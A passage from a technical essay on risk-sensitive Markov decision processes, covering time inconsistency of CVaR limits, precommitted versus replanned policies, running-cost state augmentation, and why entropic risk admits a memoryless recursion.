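| A–B′–C | 70 | 80 or 160 | 96 |
| A–B′–B–C | 65 | 125 | 125 |
| A–B′, then through B if normal, direct if busy | 65 | 80 or 160 | 96 |

Both of the best policies begin by driving to B′. Suppose the traveller arrives there in busy traffic and solves the problem again. The direct road now has a CVaR of 150 minutes, while the road through B is certain to take 115, so the traveller turns towards B. In normal traffic the road through B is also better, at 55 minutes against 60. The traveller therefore always drives A–B′–B–C, which takes 65 or 125 minutes. The route A–B–C takes 60 or 120, so it is five minutes faster whatever the traffic.

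This works the same way as the coin example. Busy days are exactly the worst fifth of days, so only the mean on busy days matters at the start, and the direct road has the lower mean. At B′ on a busy day, the worst fifth is taken over busy days only, so it is the worst 4% of all days.

A traveller who foresaw this change of mind would see that the real choice was between A–B–C and A–B′–B–C, and would take A–B–C, with a CVaR of 120 minutes. A traveller who could keep to the original plan would have a CVaR of 96 minutes, 24 minutes lower.

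### Limits that hold at the start and fail later

A plan that meets a limit at the start can also break it when re-evaluated later. In the coin example, the gamble meets a CVaR limit of 5 at α = 0.5 before the toss but exceeds it at A. The same happens with a limit of 0.2 on the probability that the cost exceeds 5, since that probability rises from 0.15 before the toss to 0.3 at A.

The best plan under a limit on a mean can also be overturned midway, even though the mean is time-consistent as an objective. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, show this with the "squander or save" problem from Haviv (1996). A person wins a lottery with probability 0.1, and afterwards either squanders money or saves it. The aim is to maximize average satisfaction while keeping the probability of bankruptcy at or below 0.3.

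| Result and choice | Satisfaction | Probability of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Win, squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win, save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose, squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose, save | 10 | 0.2 |

Before the draw, the best plan that does not randomize is to squander after a win and save after a loss. Its probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is below the limit of 0.3, and its average satisfaction is 14. But squandering after a win makes bankruptcy certain, so a winner who applies the same limit again has to save.

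The conflict goes away if the limit depends on the result of the draw, with 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss. Chow and Pavone derive a Bellman equation for choosing such limits. The solution they work out is to save in both cases, which gives an average satisfaction of 12. This seems to be a mistake, because the limits 1 and 0.2 satisfy the equation's conditions and give 14.

Entropic risk is also time-consistent as an objective but not as a limit. In their 2012 paper, Osogami and Morimura have the traveller minimise the mean time while keeping the entropic risk at β = 0.1 to at most 130 minutes. The best policy is again to drive to B′ and then go through B only if the traffic is normal. It has a mean of 71.2 minutes and an entropic risk of 127.8. But at B′ in busy traffic, the direct road has an entropic risk of 143.9, which is over the limit, so the traveller again ends up on A–B′–B–C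 every time.

Osogami and Morimura prove that, given a suitable objective, a limit does not cause this problem if any policy that meets it now will still meet it in every later state. A limit on the largest possible total cost has this property, because new information can only rule outcomes out. One can also impose the property by requiring the policy to meet the limit in every state that the agent might reach. The traveller then has to take A–B–C, with a mean of 72 minutes instead of 71.2, and the lottery player has to save after a win, with a satisfaction of 12 instead of 14. The losses are small in these small examples, but the requirement is much stricter than a limit on whole trajectories.

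A plan can also break the limit today but meet it when re-evaluated tomorrow. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2007), in *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle*, construct a case with six equally likely outcomes, three after an "up" move and three after a "down" move. Turned into costs and shifted so that none is negative, the outcomes are 32, 10 and 8 after up and 42, 0 and 0 after down. With α = 2/3 and a budget of 22, the limit holds tomorrow whatever happens, because the worst two outcomes average 21 after either move. The limit fails today because the worst four outcomes are 42, 32, 10 and 8, which average 23. Today's average is higher because these four include all three outcomes from up and only one from down, rather than two from each.

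### Is inconsistency a defect?

Chow and Pavone write that applying a risk measure once, from the start, generally leads to "irrational" behaviour. Osogami and Morimura call consistency a minimal requirement for rational decisions. They borrow an argument from George Ainslie's work on people who discount the future inconsistently. Such a person sells her winter coat cheaply each spring, when winter seems remote, and buys it back at a high price each autumn, so a consistent trader can profit from her indefinitely. Osogami and Morimura hold that the same can happen to an agent whose attitude to risk is inconsistent.

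But the loss comes from switching plans. The traveller who keeps to the plan made at A never takes the road from B′ to B in busy traffic, and has the lowest CVaR of any policy. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) calls this approach "precommitted" CVaR, as opposed to "fixed" CVaR, which applies the same α again at every state. If the limit concerns whole trajectories, precommitment is the right approach. An operator who records the total costs of a thousand runs of the coin example and averages the worst half will find about 3 if the agent gambled as planned and 4 if it switched plans at A. Shapiro concedes that an inconsistent policy can still be carried out, and presents his principle as one more consideration.

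The critics can reply that agents rarely leave a plan alone. Osogami and Morimura describe a learning system that repeatedly updates its estimates and chooses again, and it may switch plans each time. This is a fair point about practice, but it does not show that the original plan was wrong. An agent can replan as often as it likes, provided that it solves the original problem. In the coin example, that means changing α from 0.5 to 1 on reaching A. In a similar example from Gagne and Dayan, α has to change from 0.1 to 1. In general, the agent needs to remember something about its past to make the right adjustment.

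Shapiro's principle is harder to dismiss. Osogami and Morimura illustrate it with a second traveller, who sets out from B′ on a busy day. Both travellers are at B′ with the same roads ahead and the same measure of risk, yet the first should drive straight to C and the second should go through B. A defender of precommitment has to say that the first traveller's limit covers all trips that begin at A, most of them in normal traffic, while the second's covers trips that begin at B′ in busy traffic. That is coherent, but the past then affects the decision through which bad outcomes the limit has already allowed for, not through anything on the road.

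Precommitment can also make an agent take risks it would refuse if it were starting afresh, as Gagne and Dayan show in a simulation. An agent starts in the top left corner of a small grid with lava below it. The reward is 3 for leaving on the right (the goal), −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling into the lava. Any move can slip down a row, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18 the precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row next to the lava, where an agent that began there with the same α would turn back. Gagne and Dayan describe it as taking risks "for the sake of its former self". The fixed-α agent also sets out for the goal, but turns back if it slips.

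So precommitment makes an agent bolder after bad luck and more cautious after good luck. In Gagne and Dayan (2021), *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, a precommitted agent passes close to a lava pit early in its route and, having survived, keeps further away from it afterwards. In the coin example, the agent at A ignores risk altogether. It would accept a gamble on a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.003 as readily as the original one, since both have a mean of 3. Someone who can see the system at A and stop it has good reason to assess the tail from there, whatever the designer chose at the start.

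Artzner and colleagues argue that intermediate information matters even for a position that nobody can change, because supervisors and shareholders monitor it along the way. Their example with six outcomes involves no decisions, so there is no plan to commit to, and the conflict is between two assessments of the same position. A supervisor who knows that the position will pass tomorrow in either case still has to reject it today. Because the supervisor has to approve or reject the position, they need one rule for both dates, even though the two assessments concern different sets of outcomes, as in the other examples. Artzner and colleagues conclude that CVaR needs care over several periods.

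The case for precommitment seems to me stronger than the case against it if the designer controls when the machine replans and people count the machine's harms run by run.

The objections matter more when an operator or supervisor judges the system midway. It is unknown whether people themselves commit to a plan or re-evaluate it along the way. Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR models to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task and found that many were markedly risk-averse, but the task was too simple to tell the two approaches apart.

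The other solution is to change the measure. Nested measures are time-consistent by construction, and so is entropic risk when it is the objective, but limiting either of them is not the same as limiting the CVaR of the total cost. *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs* (Feinberg and Ding, 2022) lists time inconsistency among the problems of static CVaR and defines a time-consistent version. In the paper's account, static CVaR corresponds to an adversary who may need to know the agent's future decisions, and the new version replaces this adversary with one who plays its own best strategy. The new measure is a lower bound on static CVaR, so a policy can meet a budget under it even though the average cost of the policy's worst trajectories exceeds that budget.

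## What must a policy remember to control the tail of total cost?

An agent that replans midway can keep to the best plan for the tail if it adjusts its objective to account for what has already happened. The right adjustment could in principle depend on every past state and action, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. But for CVaR, the agent needs only the current state, the time and the cost so far. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) showed this in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* by turning the problem into an ordinary MDP with a larger state. Researchers call this state augmentation, and Wang and Chapman trace it back at least to a 1977 paper that added a "summary space" to expected utility problems.

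### Fix a threshold and keep a running total

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula, the lowest CVaR that any policy π can reach is

min over π of min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊]/α }.

Two minimisations can trade places without changing the result, so the planner can fix η first and look for the best policy afterwards:

min over η of { η + (1/α) · min over π of E[(C − η)₊] }.

The inner problem asks for the lowest average of the final excess over η. That excess is not a sum of step costs, but the planner can compute it at the end of the run from the total. So let the state include x, the cost so far, and let W_t(s, x) be the smallest expected final excess for a system in state s at step t that has already incurred x. At the end, W_T(s, x) = (x − η)₊. Before that,

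W_t(s, x) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W_{t+1}(s′, x + c(s, a)).

This is the Bellman equation from the first section, except that the state is the pair (s, x) and the step cost changes x instead of appearing as a separate term. The planner solves the equation backwards for each η, computes η + W_0(s₀, 0)/α for the starting state s₀, and keeps the η that gives the lowest result. The policy for that η has the lowest CVaR of all policies, including those that remember the full history. It needs no randomisation and depends on the history only through the accumulated cost, as Chávez and Li (2026) prove for a wider class of measures in *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control*.

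Once η is fixed, the objective is an expected value, and a plan that is best for an expected value stays best at every later point. This explains why the two travellers in the previous section should take different roads from B′, even though both are there in busy traffic. The traveller from A plans with η = 65 minutes and has used 10, which leaves 55. Every route from B′ takes longer than 55 minutes, so only the mean matters, and the direct road has the lower mean (86 minutes against 115). The traveller who sets out from B′ plans with η = 115 and should take the road through B, which takes exactly 115 minutes, because the direct road exceeds η by 35 minutes one time in five.

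### An example in which memory lowers the tail

A run begins with a cost of 0 or 5, each with probability 0.5. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The state at this choice is the same after either first cost, so a memoryless policy has to treat the two cases alike. The objective is to minimize the CVaR of total cost at α = 0.4.

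| Policy | Possible totals | CVaR, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 4, 9 | 9 |
| Always gamble | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 10.625 |
| Pay after 0, gamble after 5 | 4, 5, 15 | 8.75 |
| Gamble after 0, pay after 5 | 0, 9, 10 | 9.375 |

The best policy pays after a cost of 0 and gambles after a cost of 5. Its total cost is 15 with probability 0.15 and 5 with probability 0.35, so its CVaR, the average over the worst 40% of runs, is (0.15 × 15 + 0.25 × 5)/0.4 = 8.75. The best memoryless policy always pays and has a CVaR of 9. Randomizing between paying and gambling does not help a memoryless agent, because the CVaR of a random mixture is never below the weighted average of the CVaRs of the policies being mixed.

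The next table shows how the method finds this policy. For each η, it lists the choices that minimise the expected excess and the resulting value of F(η) = η + E[(C − η)₊]/α.

| η | After 0 | After 5 | Expected excess over η | F(η), α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gamble | Gamble | 5.5 | 13.75 |
| 4 | Pay | Gamble | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | Pay | Gamble | 1.5 | 8.75 |
| 7 | Pay | Pay | 1 | 9.5 |
| 9 | Pay | Pay | 0 | 9 |

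F falls to 8.75 at η = 5, rises, and falls again to 9 at η = 9. For a single policy F is convex, so any local minimum is also the global one. Here the policy changes with η, and the minimum of several convex functions need not be convex. A search that starts at η = 9 and only moves downhill would stay there and return the policy that always pays, so the planner has to check the whole range of η.

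The expected excess in the fourth column does not depend on α, so the same column can be used to find the best policy for every tail mass. Always paying is best when α is below 0.375, and always gambling is best when α is above 0.875. Between these values, it is best to pay after 0 and gamble after 5.

### What the policy does with the record

Let r = η − x be the room left below the threshold η after a cost of x. With η = 5, a first cost of 0 leaves r = 5. The sure cost of 4 then adds nothing to the excess, while the gamble adds 5 with probability 0.3, or 1.5 on average, so the agent takes the sure cost. A first cost of 5 leaves r = 0. The sure cost then adds 4 to the excess and the gamble adds 3 on average, so the agent gambles.

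For other values of η, the agent pays if the room is between about 1.4 and 10, accepting a mean cost of 4 instead of 3, and gambles if the room is smaller. If the room is more than 10, neither choice can push the total over η.

Once the accumulated cost exceeds η, the excess is C − η, so minimising its average means minimising the expected remaining cost. The policy is then risk-neutral, like the agent at A in the previous section.

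Controlling a quantile requires the same record but leads to different behaviour. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) adds the remaining level to the state and gives each run a final value of 1 if that level is still at or above zero, and 0 otherwise. The best policy maximises the probability of keeping total cost within the original level. Once a run exceeds that level, all actions are equally good because its final value is 0 whatever the agent does.

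The same construction works when CVaR is a limit and the aim is to maximise reward. The limit CVaR_α(C) ≤ d holds if, for some η,

E[(C − η)₊] ≤ α(d − η).

For a fixed η this is a limit on an average, so the planner can apply methods for constrained MDPs to the larger state, repeat this for other values of η and keep the policy with the highest reward. Take the robot from the first section, with d = 25 and α = 0.1. If η = 20, the robot may spend an average of at most half a step per episode in hazards beyond its first 20 steps in them. Those first 20 steps don't count toward the limit, but each one leaves fewer uncounted steps for the rest of the episode. A robot with a CVaR budget is therefore likely to use many of them whenever a hazard lies on a shortcut.

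### How large the problem becomes

If costs are never negative, a run whose total has passed η can't come back below it. From then on the best policy minimises the expected remaining cost, however far above η the total is. The policy therefore needs to track the total only up to η, and can use a single value for all totals at or above it.

The planner also doesn't need a separate calculation for each η. If the table lists the room r instead of the cost so far, the final excess is (−r)₊, which doesn't depend on η, so one backward pass gives the best expected excess for every starting room. Since F(η) is at least η, only values of η up to the budget d can show that the CVaR is at most d.

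Suppose there are 10,000 states, step costs are whole numbers and the budget is at most 1,000. The room takes 1,001 values, so the larger problem has about 10 million pairs of state and room. At eight bytes per number, the table for one step takes about 80 megabytes, and the planner needs only the table for the next step to compute the current one. Storing the policy for 1,000 steps, at one byte per choice, takes about 10 gigabytes. An ordinary computer can handle this. Treating every possible history as a separate state would be infeasible after a few dozen steps.

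The table grows quickly when the costs aren't whole numbers. The planner can round each step cost up to a multiple of some spacing Δ. The computed CVaR is then never below the true one, and over T steps it is too high by at most TΔ. With 1,000 steps and Δ = 0.01, the error is at most 10, but the room takes 100,001 values and the table has a billion entries. If costs can be negative, a run that has passed the threshold η can return below it, so the record has to continue above η. If the number of steps is fixed, the planner can make every step cost non-negative by adding the same constant to each. This raises every total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged, but it widens the range that the record must cover.

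Some problems end when the system reaches a final state, not at a deadline. For these, *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) adds the rounded running cost and the current step to the state, and moves the system to the final state after a fixed number of steps. It then solves this larger problem with a linear program over expected visits, like the one in the first section. This approximates the original problem as closely as desired if the cut-off is late enough, but each extra step adds another layer of states.

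### Tracking a risk level instead

Many researchers considered a running total impractical because it can take any value in a continuous and possibly unbounded range. The current tail mass, or risk level, seemed easier to handle because it lies between 0 and 1. A policy might therefore store the risk level instead and update it after each step. In the previous section's coin example, an agent can replan safely if it changes α from 0.5 to 1 on reaching A.

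The update rests on a decomposition that Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, attribute to Pflug and Pichler. Suppose that the next state is s with probability p(s), and that a share y(s) of the runs through s belongs to the worst fraction α of all runs. These shares have to add up to the whole tail, so Σ p(s)·y(s) = α. The CVaR is the highest average that any such division of the tail produces:

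CVaR_α(C) = max over y of (1/α) Σ p(s) · y(s) · CVaR_{y(s)}(C | s).

In the example with first costs of 0 and 5, if the policy pays after 0 and gambles after 5, the worst 40% of runs all come from the half that began with 5. The shares are therefore 0 after a first cost of 0 and 0.8 after a first cost of 5. The worst 80% of the runs that began with 5 have an average total cost of (0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 5)/0.8 = 8.75, as before.

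Applying the decomposition at every step gives a recursion over pairs of state and risk level. For a fixed policy, this recursion computes the correct CVaR. In 2015 Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed also using it to choose a policy, by selecting the action with the lowest CVaR at each pair of state and risk level. This approach seemed to have two advantages. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1 whatever the units of cost, so a fixed grid covers them, and a single table would give the best policy for every starting α.

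Others built on the method, and Hau and colleagues list an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They also show that the method can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is.

### A recursion that understates the tail

Their counterexample has only one decision. It is stated here in costs, so gains are negative. A run starts in state s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.5 each. Starting in s₂ costs −10. In s₁ the agent can choose a safe action that costs 0 or a gamble that costs 50 with probability 0.4 and −100 with probability 0.6. The agent wants the lowest CVaR at α = 0.5.

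If the agent plays safe, the worst half of the runs are those that begin in s₁, and they all cost 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of runs that cost 50 and three-fifths of those that cost −10, so the CVaR is (0.2 × 50 − 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = 14. The best attainable CVaR is therefore 0.

The recursion divides the tail between the two states. If a share y of the runs through s₁ belongs to the tail, the rest of the tail comes from s₂. The table gives the resulting average for each action.

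| Share y of runs through s₁ | Play safe | Gamble | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.4 | −6 | 14 | −6 |
| 0.6 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −40 | −40 |

A policy has to commit to one action, and its CVaR is the largest number in that action's column, which is 0 for playing safe and 14 for gambling. The recursion instead takes the lower number in each row and then the largest of these. The result is −4, which is not the CVaR of any policy.

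The recursion swaps a minimum and a maximum. The correct calculation is the minimum over policies of the maximum over divisions of the tail, because which runs are worst depends on the policy. The recursion computes the maximum over divisions of the minimum over policies, as though the agent could learn how the tail was divided before choosing its action. It assumes the agent takes the gamble at y = 1 and the safe choice at y = 0.4. Some earlier proofs assumed that the order makes no difference, which is true when the problem has a saddle point, but this problem has none.

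Choosing last can only help the agent, so the recursion either gives the correct CVaR or understates it. Understating is the dangerous error for a safety limit. If we add 100 to every cost in the example, so that none is negative, the best attainable CVaR is 100 but the recursion gives 96. A planner with a limit of 98 would wrongly conclude that some policy meets it. The recursion also gives no reason to prefer the safe action. Its maximum is at y = 0.6, where the two actions tie, and if the planner breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, the true CVaR with the original costs is 14.

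The recursion gives the correct answer in many cases, including 8.75 in the earlier example with first costs of 0 and 5, which makes it easy to trust. Hau and colleagues suspect that researchers missed the error because the recursion is sound for evaluating a policy. With a fixed policy, the table has only one column, so there is no minimum to put in the wrong place. A policy that uses the cost so far also counts as fixed, provided that the recursion runs on the enlarged state. One could therefore find a policy with Bäuerle and Ott's method and check its CVaR with the recursion over risk levels.

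Hau and colleagues show that a similar decomposition by Ni and Lai (2022) for EVaR, the entropic bound on CVaR, is wrong even for a fixed policy, and that it too understates the risk. They derive a version that correctly evaluates a fixed policy, but it fails in the same way as CVaR's when the planner uses it to choose actions.

### Why quantiles escape the problem

A risk-level recursion does work for VaR. In costs, its decomposition is

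VaR_α(C) = min over y of max over s of VaR_{y(s)}(C | s), with Σ p(s)·y(s) ≤ α.

The allowance y(s) is the largest share of the runs through s that may exceed the level. The total exceeds a level x in at most a fraction α of runs exactly when there are allowances that average at most α and are met in every state. In the coin example with α = 0.2, the planner can set the allowance to 0 at heads and 0.4 at A. The gamble at A costs 10 with probability 0.3, which is within the allowance, so the VaR before the toss is 0.

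To find the lowest VaR, the planner minimises over both allowances and policies. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so the agent can choose its action after the allowances without changing the minimum. In the CVaR recursion, however, the tail is divided so as to maximise the CVaR that the agent is trying to minimise.

When the cost distribution has gaps, a quantile can take a range of values, and the quantile recursion must use the correct end of that range. Hau and colleagues correct a recursion by Li and colleagues (2022) that used the wrong end. If a cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 is a median, so the choice of end can change the result from 0 to 1.

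### One risk level, three different actions

Hau and colleagues' example shows that the recursion can fail, and Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain when it does. They treat the recursion's result as a table that assigns an action to each pair of state and risk level. The recursion's value for such a policy is correct only if every history can be given a risk level in a way that meets all three of the following conditions. The levels must match the runs that make up the tail, they must average correctly from each step to the next, and the table must prescribe, at each of those levels, the action that the policy took.

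These conditions conflict in an example that Godbout and Durand adapt from Hau and colleagues, with three actions in state s₁. If the starting level is 0.5, the recursion reaches s₁ with level 0.5, and the table prescribes a₂ at that level. But if the agent takes a₂, the worst half of all runs consists of every run through s₁, so the correct level there is 1. At level 1 the table prescribes a₁, so no level is both correct for a₂ and one at which the agent takes it. As a result, the recursion's value is too favourable and its policy does not take the best action, a₃. Memoryless policies avoid this conflict because they take the same action at every risk level.

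One might hope to repair the method with a better way of computing the table. Godbout and Durand show that this can't work if the table is supposed to serve every starting level. They compute the best policy in the example at three starting levels and follow the correct risk level to s₁:

| Starting level α | Correct level at s₁ | Best action at s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | a₂ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | a₃ |
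| 0.75 | 0.5 | a₁ |

A policy that depends only on the state and the current risk level would have to take three different actions for the same state and risk level, because the right action also depends on the α at which the run began. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest, as they say methods based on accumulated cost do.

The comparison understates the value of those methods, however. If the record is the room left below η, the best action depends only on the state, the time and the room. The starting α affects only the choice of the initial room. A single table of these actions therefore contains the best policy for every α, as in the example with first costs of 0 and 5. The risk-level approach was supposed to provide this property.

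### Making the running total practical

Bäuerle and Ott's method is correct but hard to use for learning from experience. Its Bellman equation has no step cost, so the learner finds out the excess only at the end of the run. A robot that enters 40 hazards gets a single bad result after 1,000 steps, with no indication of which steps caused it.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread the excess over the steps instead. In costs, they charge each step

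(x + c − η)₊ − (x − η)₊,

which is the amount by which that step increases the excess. The charges along a run add up to the final excess, because each step's subtracted term cancels the previous step's first term. With η = 25, the robot's first 25 steps in hazards are free and every later one has a charge of 1, at the moment it happens. Chávez and Li use the same device for a wider class of measures.

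The change also fixes a problem that arises when there is no final step. Planners then often start from a guess, usually zero everywhere, and apply the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle. A discount factor γ below 1, which makes later costs count less, ensures that they do. But with no step cost in the equation, a table of zeros already satisfies it, so the values never change. Muni and colleagues show that zero is the only bounded solution, and that the original equation leads to the right values only if the starting guess belongs to a narrow class of unbounded functions. With the charges included, the calculation converges to the right values from any bounded guess. The record can also be limited to a finite range, since beyond it the best expected charge no longer changes.

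With a discount factor γ of 0.95, costs tomorrow count only 0.95 as much as costs today. The same room then covers more of them, so the agent has to divide the remaining room by 0.95 after each step. The room can then be fractional even when the costs are whole numbers, so the planner has to round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues round up in one calculation and down in another, which gives an upper and a lower bound on the best CVaR. For a grid with spacing Δ, each bound is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the true value.

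This guarantee can be weak for small α. For example, with step costs of up to 10, a discount factor of 0.95 and a record that takes about 5,000 values from −200 to 200, the spacing between values is 0.08. At α = 0.05 the error bound is then about 30, while the largest possible total is 200. The error can be much smaller in practice. Muni and colleagues tested the method on a small grid where a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater, and the gap between the upper and lower calculations vanished as the spacing between the record's values shrank.

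They also tested a version that learns without a model. The agent can use each observed step to update its estimates for every value of the record, since it knows how each value would have changed. With 5,000 values of the record, this version agreed closely with the model-based calculation for most values of α, but not between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from a short route past the craters to a longer, safer one. Both versions need only one run to cover all values of α. The experiments used tables over a small set of states, and Muni and colleagues leave combining the method with neural networks to future work.

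The record enlarges the computation much more than it enlarges the amount of data needed. Chávez and Li assume that a planner doesn't know the transition probabilities but can draw sample next states for any state and action at every step, and that step costs lie between 0 and 1. With S states, A actions and T steps, they show that about

S · A · T⁴ · L²/ε²

samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose risk is within ε of the lowest possible. The number of values of the record appears only inside the logarithm. Given the cost of a step, the agent knows exactly how the record changes, so there is nothing about it to estimate.

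L measures how steeply the quantity inside the average rises with the total cost. For the mean, L is 1 and the bound matches the best possible rate. For CVaR, L is 1/α, so at α = 0.05 the general bound is 400 times as large as for the mean. The true requirement may be lower than this upper bound. The best policy can switch abruptly as the record changes, as it does at a room of about 1.4 in the example above. This complicates the proof, so Chávez and Li replace the best policy with a randomised one that changes gradually and is almost as good.

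Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, extend the record to other ways of discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, a cost t steps ahead counts 1/(1 + t) as much as one today, so the weight halves over the first step but falls by only an eleventh over the tenth. The agent therefore rescales its record by a different factor at each step, and the policy must also depend on the time. For a known, finite number of steps, they prove that backward calculation over state, time and record gives the best policy for any risk measure in a broad class. For problems without an end, they propose following that policy up to a chosen time and then switching to an ordinary risk-neutral one, and they bound the loss this causes.

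Their results cover the optimized certainty equivalents, the class that Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, use as the framework for their overview of the field. In costs, such a measure has the form

min over η of { η + E[u(C − η)] },

where u is a function that says how heavily to count costs above and below η. CVaR uses u(y) = y₊/α, and entropic risk uses u(y) = (exp(βy) − 1)/β. The recipe of fixing η, keeping a running total and searching over η works for all of them.

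In one of Moghimi and colleagues' examples, the choice of discounting alters the effect of risk aversion. An agent on a grid can head for one of six targets, which differ in distance and in the average and spread of their payoffs. The best target is different for each of the six combinations of two kinds of discounting and three degrees of risk aversion. The risk-neutral agent chooses a nearer target under hyperbolic discounting than under exponential discounting, but both risk-averse agents choose a more distant one.

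Discounting in a safety limit needs its own justification. Muni and colleagues point out that in their test a crater late in the run counts for less than one at the beginning. A policy can therefore meet a limit on the discounted tail even though it would exceed the budget if late accidents counted in full.

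## Which tail measures need no memory of past cost?

A planner that minimises CVaR has to add the cost so far to the state, which can make the problem a thousand times larger. Entropic risk, the exponentially weighted measure that Howard and Matheson brought to MDPs in 1972, avoids this because the action that minimises it depends only on the state and the time. A low entropic risk also puts an upper bound on CVaR, so a planner can use it to find policies that meet a CVaR limit. Applying CVaR separately at every step also avoids the running total, but the result is no longer the CVaR of the total cost.

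### A recursion without a running total

Suppose that a run has cost x so far and that the rest of it will cost a random amount Y. The exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(β(x + Y)) = exp(βx) · exp(βY).

The past cost x is already known when the planner chooses an action, so in exp(β(x + Y)) = exp(βx) · exp(βY), where Y is the future cost, the factor exp(βx) is a positive number that is the same for every action. The action that minimizes the average of exp(βY) therefore also minimizes the average of exp(β(x + Y)), whatever x is. The excess over a threshold, (x + Y − η)₊, does not factor this way, so a CVaR planner needs x.

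Let U_t(s) be the lowest average of exp(β × remaining cost) for a system in state s at step t. After the last step nothing remains to pay, so U_T(s) = 1. Before that,

U_t(s) = min over a of [ exp(β·c(s, a)) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U_{t+1}(s′) ].

Writing V_t(s) = (1/β) log U_t(s) converts this back into units of cost:

V_t(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + (1/β) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(β·V_{t+1}(s′)) ].

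This is the ordinary Bellman equation with the entropic risk in place of the average over next states. Solving it takes about as much computation as minimizing the mean cost.

The agent again chooses between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's entropic risk is (1/β) log(0.7 + 0.3·exp(10β)). At β = 0.1 this is 4.16, so the agent takes the certain cost. At β = 0.05 it is 3.56, so the agent gambles. The two options tie at β ≈ 0.087. A past cost of 0, 5 or 5,000 adds the same amount to the entropic risk of both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

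In the previous section, when the first cost was either 0 or 5, the policy with the lowest CVaR at α = 0.4 paid after 0 and gambled after 5. Under entropic risk, no value of β makes that policy better than both always paying and always gambling. Whether this is a drawback depends on the harm. If a basin floods at 100 units, an operator who has already let in 95 should behave differently from one who has let in 5, but an operator who minimises entropic risk will behave the same in both cases.

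The past matters again when the agent maximises reward under an entropic limit. The limit Ent_β(C) ≤ d is the same as E[exp(βC)] ≤ exp(βd), and with a multiplier λ the planner maximises E[R] − λE[exp(βC)]. Once a run has cost x, the part that the agent can still influence is

E[future reward] − λ·exp(βx)·E[exp(βY)].

The weight on future risk is now λ·exp(βx), so at β = 0.1 every 10 units of past cost raise it by a factor of about 2.7, and the best policy depends on x. A planner can avoid this dependence by minimising the entropic risk of cost minus reward, but that no longer limits the cost itself.

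### Why CVaR has no such recursion

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) calls entropic risk the only risk measure with a dynamic-programming decomposition. That is too strong without conditions, since quantiles have a recursion over risk levels. The precise result is a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*. It concerns rules that assign a risk to a final cost at every time, given what is known by then. The rule must be monotone and translation-invariant and must give a cost of zero a risk of zero. The theorem adds four conditions:

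- Law invariance: the risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the total cost.
- Time consistency: replacing the total cost by its risk at some later time leaves the risk at the start unchanged, so ρ₀(C) = ρ₀(ρ_t(C)).
- Relevance: any positive cost that has a positive probability has a positive risk. VaR fails this, because it ignores costs with a probability below α.
- Richness: new continuous randomness arrives at every step, so the rule has to cope with every possible distribution.

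Under these conditions the rule must be entropic risk for some fixed β. The mean is the limit as β → 0, and the worst case is the limit as β → ∞. Negative values of β also satisfy the conditions, but they describe an agent that seeks risk.

The proof starts from very small bets. Suppose the rule assigns risk h to a fair coin toss that raises or lowers the cost by ε. Consider a random walk in which each step is this toss minus h. Each step has zero risk, and by time consistency so does the walk's total change. If the walk stops when it gets close to 0 or 10, its starting point must therefore be the risk of the resulting two-outcome cost. Entropic risk with a suitable β also assigns h to the toss, so it assigns the same risk to the two-outcome cost. As ε shrinks, the risk of tiny coin tosses thus determines the risk of every two-outcome cost, and Kupper and Schachermayer build all other distributions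 from a tree of such costs.

Coherence is the set of properties that lets a designer change units or divide a budget among subsystems. Among time-consistent measures that depend only on the distribution of total cost, only the mean and the worst case are coherent. A designer who chooses any other coherent measure of that distribution loses time consistency.

If translation invariance is not required, more measures are time-consistent. Kupper and Schachermayer show that u⁻¹(E[u(C)]) is time-consistent for any continuous, strictly increasing u. But with these measures the past cost affects the choice, unless u is linear or exponential. Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR, with η fixed, is close to this case.

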